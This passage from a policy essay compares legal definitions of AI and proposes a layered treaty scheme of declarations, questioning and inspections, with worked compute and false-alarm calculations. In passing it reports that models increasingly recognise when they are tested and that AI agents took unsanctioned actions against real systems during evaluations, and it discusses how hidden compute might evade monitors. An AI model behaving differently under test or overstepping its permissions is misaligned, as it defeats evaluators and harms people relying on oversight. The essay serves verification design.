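| Definition | Large run | Lean run | Post-training | Spiking network | Robot fleet | Algorithm team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI system | In | In | In | In | In | Only its test models |
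| EU, general-purpose model | In once released or used | In once released or used | Model in, but the group is probably not its provider | Out | Probably out | Out |
| California, above 10^26 | In | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Out | Out | Out |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI score | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Far below 100% | Far below 100% | Nothing to test |
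| CSET's "general AI" of 2022 | In | In | In | In | In | In, if the team wants broad ability |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Banned | Banned | Banned | Doubtful | Banned if inspectors count the robots together | Banned as research |

Under the EU rules, the post-training group would not normally count as the provider of a new model, because it adds only an eighth of the original computation and the threshold is a third. The robot fleet probably falls outside the EU definition because the Commission's rule of thumb covers models that generate language, images or video.

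### Why the definitions miss what they miss

California's threshold covers one of the six programmes. The OECD's and CSET's definitions cover nearly all of them, but also thousands of harmless projects, and they include nothing an outsider could look for. Definitions that are easier to check from outside generally depend more on how companies were building language models in about 2024. Definitions based on ability avoid that dependence but require a finished system to test.

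The individual misses have different causes:

- The lean run needs fewer operations than the threshold assumed.
- The post-training group relies on computation that someone else has already done.
- The robot fleet spreads its computation over many places.
- The spiking network does not work in units that the rules count.
- The algorithm team has not built a model of any importance.

The lean run has worried people who design agreements. backslashN points to the Plan A framework, which assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous. That fear seems premature for the lean run, since satellites can probably find a 16-megawatt site. But after two more years of sixfold annual improvement, the same run would need only about 450 H100s.

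The draft treaty does best because it combines limits on total computation, limits on hardware and a ban on some research. A programme that complies with one of these may still violate another. The specification below uses the same approach and is meant to fix the places where it fails. The sample wording is illustrative, and a real text would need annexes.

### What a shared definition should cover

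| Item | Sample wording | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "AI activity means researching AI methods, or training, holding or running a model, whether or not outsiders use it." | Papers and hiring for research, chips and power for training, customers for running. Holding a model leaves almost no sign |
| Technique | "This applies to every technique and every kind of hardware." | A system that learns many new tasks from few examples |
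| Purpose | "An activity is exempt if it has a permitted purpose and its scale, staff and data fit that purpose." | Purchases or hiring that do not fit |
| Military programmes | "Military and intelligence bodies are covered. Inspections of their sites may follow a separate procedure." | The same buildings, power lines and deliveries as at a civilian site |

The wording has to name four activities because each leaves different evidence, and because a rule that applies only from release takes effect too late. 机器之心 points out that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scored well above the company's best public model.

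Running a model and doing AI research are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Under a treaty, a company could say it was only running an approved model while that model was designing its successor. The company would be both running a model and doing research, so it should have to declare both activities.

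A shared definition must be neutral between techniques, but neutrality does not help inspectors find an unfamiliar programme. Hannas and colleagues call the discovery of alternative AI programmes "a large part of any global monitoring regime" and admit that they may have overlooked something important in a provincial laboratory. Inspectors need a feature to look for, and fast learning across many tasks is probably the best candidate. This criterion would cover the spiking network if the network's success with simple games extended to other kinds of task.

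Purpose is the easiest item to abuse. The draft treaty permits research on "robotics for specific tasks", and the robot fleet's owner would certainly claim that moving boxes is a specific task. A consistency test, like the one for toxic chemicals, would help a little. For example, if the firm also collected recordings of people cooking and talking, its data would no longer fit the stated purpose.

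*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a plan to slow AI down that requires a similar distinction. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power and shift some of it away from research on capabilities. In the paper's example, that research takes 66% of a company's computing power without the plan and 20% with it. A company would have a strong motive to relabel capabilities research as other work. A definition should therefore use purpose only to exempt an activity, and the owner should have to show that the exemption applies.

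The draft treaty allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at military sites. Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces may want no monitoring at all, and that other parties may see special treatment as unfair. The compromise seems right, as long as the same definition applies to military sites. A defence ministry would then have to declare that a programme exists, even if inspectors saw less of it.

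### Counting operations, sites and abilities

| Item | Sample wording | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | "Count every operation that went into the model, including post-training and synthetic data, whoever performed it." | Logs that match the number of chip-hours available |
| Linked sites | "Chips count together if they contribute to the same model within twelve months, wherever they are." | Regular exchanges of model updates between sites |
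| Other hardware | "A device counts if someone uses it, or designed it, to train or run AI." | Orders for unusual chips, including from older factories |
| Ability | "A system is in scope if it passes the tasks in Annex B under the conditions stated there." | None until a tester has access |

Counting all the computation that went into a model would cover the post-training group, whose total becomes 4.5 × 10^24. But some of that computation happened in another country, perhaps years earlier, so the group would need the original developer's figures. The rule would also cover anyone who adjusts a large open model on a laptop, unless it set a separate minimum for the added training, such as the draft treaty's 10^23.

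Dean and Larsen propose a fuller record than most. Each company would log every job in a database, with the hours used on each type of chip, the user, the model and the kind of work. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is impressive if it works, and may be good enough for comparing budgets. But if a company has 100,000 H100s and inspectors lose track of 6% of their time, the missing computation in a year is:

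6,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^25 operations

That is more than the whole lean run. Accounts of this kind can show roughly how a company uses its chips, but they cannot rule out one secret model.

The robot fleet shows why linked sites need their own rule. Suppose each robot has a tenth of an H100's speed and memory, and the firm keeps 100 robots in each of 200 warehouses. Each warehouse then has ten H100-equivalents, below the draft treaty's limit of 16. The robots learn for eight hours a night at 40% of their speed, and the links between them do not slow them down:

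- one warehouse alone would take about 24 years to reach 10^24 operations;
- all 200 together would take 44 days.

The draft counts chips together if they work on the same job, and it forbids owners from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. The fleet is therefore formally a covered cluster, and the owner would have to keep it in a declared facility, which is hardly practical for robots working in 200 warehouses. A better rule would let the owner declare the network and leave the robots where they are. Scher and Thiergart discuss the same danger with clusters of about 5,000 chips, which might each look too small for a large run but could carry one out together.

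The definition of hardware is harder to widen. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better chips and training methods to let a given amount of computation run on consumer devices, which are far too numerous to list. The sample wording instead defines hardware by how someone uses it. This covers the spiking network's chips however low their rating in H100-equivalents, but inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips as they leave a few factories. They would still want a list of AI chips to count, with the wider wording covering devices that aren't on it.

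Ability has no natural unit either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A rule about systems "20% more capable" than today's would therefore have no definite meaning. A list of tasks to pass is better, provided the annex specifies the test conditions, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's scores. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing inside a secure part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This could prove that the tested model is the one in use, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

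A model's failure on a test would still prove little about what it cannot do. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that nobody can yet establish the most a model can do. Scher suggests combining a maximum score on tests of AI research with a limit on the training data, such as allowing no more than 5% of it to be program code. An inspector can check the data limit without trusting the model's behaviour.

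The conditions should also cover containment. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten capability evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

### Declaring, designating, amending and translating

| Item | Sample wording | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | "An organisation must declare an AI activity that aims at broad ability or passes any limit in Annex A." | A declaration that conflicts with papers, purchases or staff lists |
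| Designation | "The technical body may add a named programme for one year, with written reasons. The host government may appeal." | A public register |
| Amendment | "The technical body reviews every number twice a year. A stricter number takes effect after 30 days unless the council rejects it." | Dated versions of the annexes |
| Languages | "The Chinese and English texts are equally authentic. 'General AI' and 通用人工智能 have only the meaning in Article 2." | Officials working in each language classify the same examples alike |

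The draft treaty already requires governments to update their register of chip clusters at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Scher would also require organisations likely to do prohibited research to declare themselves and register their research plans in advance. It would then be hard for a laboratory to claim that unregistered work was an honest misunderstanding.

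The duty to report should fall on the organisation that does the work. A rule requiring cloud-computing companies to report their customers, much as banks report suspicious payments, would miss the spiking network, the robot fleet and the algorithm team. These programmes compute on their own premises, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such computing passes through no intermediary.

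Other governments also cannot rely much on a declaration if they cannot see the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a mild example. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, mainly to avoid helping other developers. That is fair for a voluntary review, but a government whose security depended on the conclusions would want its own experts to see the evidence. A treaty should therefore specify who may see which evidence.

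Designation can cover an unusual programme before anyone has written a rule for it, and the spiking network is the obvious candidate. But under the draft, the United States or China could use its veto to protect its own programmes, and neither is likely to give up that power. The most negotiators could get might be a requirement to publish each veto with reasons, so that the other side would at least know which programmes to examine.

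The draft schedules a review conference every three years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 216 between conferences. The draft allows faster emergency changes, but they lapse unless the council approves them. The sample wording reverses that default, so the stricter limit would stay in place if the council deadlocked. A country that wanted looser limits would object to this.

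The last item matters because *tongyong rengong zhineng* has three English translations, and a government could choose whichever suited it. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a term has the same meaning in each authentic text, but this does not help much if the terms never had the same meaning. It would be more useful to attach worked examples, as the IAEA did with its imaginary Ruritania, and have officials classify them separately in each language before anyone signs.

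### Five hundred false alarms

The obvious objection to all this is that a wide definition would swamp the inspectors. Suppose it covers 10,000 laboratories, of which five are of real concern. A first check, such as a search of papers and purchases, correctly flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- true flags: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- false flags: 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about one flag in 112 is right, even though the check is correct about 95% of the time. With the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year, visiting every flagged laboratory would take 25 years if they were all in one country. The draft also allows military strikes, so some false flags could have extremely serious consequences.

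These numbers are hypothetical, but real monitoring would face the same problem. Someone might search for secret data centres by looking for heavy, steady electricity use, but cryptocurrency mines use electricity in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Millions of customers use about as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster. A 5% false-alarm rate among one million of them would produce 50,000 false flags.

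A narrower definition reduces the number, but it can also exclude laboratories that matter. For example, it might cover only 500 laboratories, all with large clusters, and include just two of the five that matter. Inspectors could instead keep the wide definition and give every flagged laboratory a second check that is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| Approach | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Dangerous laboratories missed |
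|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide definition, one check | 4.5 | 500 | 1 in 112 | 0.5 |
| Narrow definition, one check | 1.8 | 25 | 1 in 15 | 3.2 |
| Wide definition, two checks | 4.05 | 25 | 1 in 7 | 0.95 |

With two checks, the wide definition produces as few false flags as the narrow one and identifies more than twice as many dangerous laboratories. The objection is therefore to acting on a single check. The calculation depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If both relied on the same published papers, the second would mostly repeat the mistakes of the first. Interviews and chip records would be a better pair.

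### Wide for declarations, narrow for inspections

This suggests a layered definition, in which the wide wording triggers only a cheap duty and each costlier duty has a narrower trigger.

| Layer | Who is in it | What they have to do | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Any organised effort to make AI more broadly capable | Fill in a short form once a year | 10,000 |
| Questions | Anyone whose form conflicts with other evidence | Show records and give interviews | About 500 |
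| Inspection | Anyone the answers do not clear, or who passes a fixed limit on computation, hardware or ability | Admit inspectors | About 30, plus those above a limit |

The workload for the first layer looks manageable. If an official needs an hour to read each form, 10,000 forms are a year's work for about six people. The second layer could be partly automated with the AI reviewers Scher describes, which would read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, protecting commercial secrets. But the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had fooled the reviewers and that the reviewers had read all the code.

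The large and lean runs would go straight to inspection because of their size, and so would the post-training group if the limits counted added training. The spiking network and the robot fleet would come under review through their declarations, and someone would have to ask what they could learn to do. If either programme went undeclared, the omission would be a reason to investigate, as it is under the Additional Protocol.

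A secret algorithm team could still escape every layer, since eight chips and twelve people leave so little to find. Scher's best answer is to have inspectors at large clusters check each training run for unfamiliar methods, because people who discover a better method will want to use it there. This should work if the discovery improves large runs, but it would fail if the discovery were so good that the team no longer needed a large cluster, which should worry inspectors most.

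Layers also create a danger. Scher warns that governments could misuse tools for checking research to repress opponents or suppress legitimate work. A register of 10,000 laboratories, with their staff and aims, would help a security service target scientists it dislikes. The form should probably name only the organisation and a responsible official.

On the other hand, declarations could start early, because filling in forms requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. If declarations started now, officials would know what a normal one looks like by the time better inspection tools exist.

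### Separate terms for separate jobs

Layering settles how one treaty might define AI, but not whether governments should use that definition everywhere. There is a good case against any single definition.

Statisticians and verifiers have conflicting needs for how often a definition changes. A statistician wants the same wording for twenty years so that the figures stay comparable, but a verifier may need a stricter limit within weeks. If a treaty's limit fell from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, any statistics based on it would show a jump in the number of restricted models, even if nobody had built a new one.

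They also conflict over secrecy. A company has to know in advance whether a law applies to it, so the law's scope and any duty to declare must be public. Monitors have good reason to keep secret some of the signs that prompt them to look more closely. If they announced that they looked for steady power use, the operator of a hidden data centre could vary its load.

| Use | Possible term | Main basis | Who changes it, and how fast |
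|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statistics | AI system | The OECD's description | Governments together, rarely |
| Domestic regulation | Regulated model or developer | Use, ability, computation or designation | Legislators and regulators, with notice |
| Verification | Declarable activity and inspectable site | The layers above | A technical body, within weeks |

With separate terms, a government could truthfully announce that it had no inspectable sites while running a large number of AI systems, and many readers would not notice the difference. A single definition is also much easier to explain to a parliament. Even so, confusion seems a smaller risk than a treaty limit that nobody dares to update because tax rules and national statistics depend on it.

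Governments could reduce the confusion by publishing a table that shows how each term applies to the same set of examples, starting with these six programmes. If American and Chinese officials disagree about how a term applies to the robot fleet, it is better to find out during negotiations than during an inspection.
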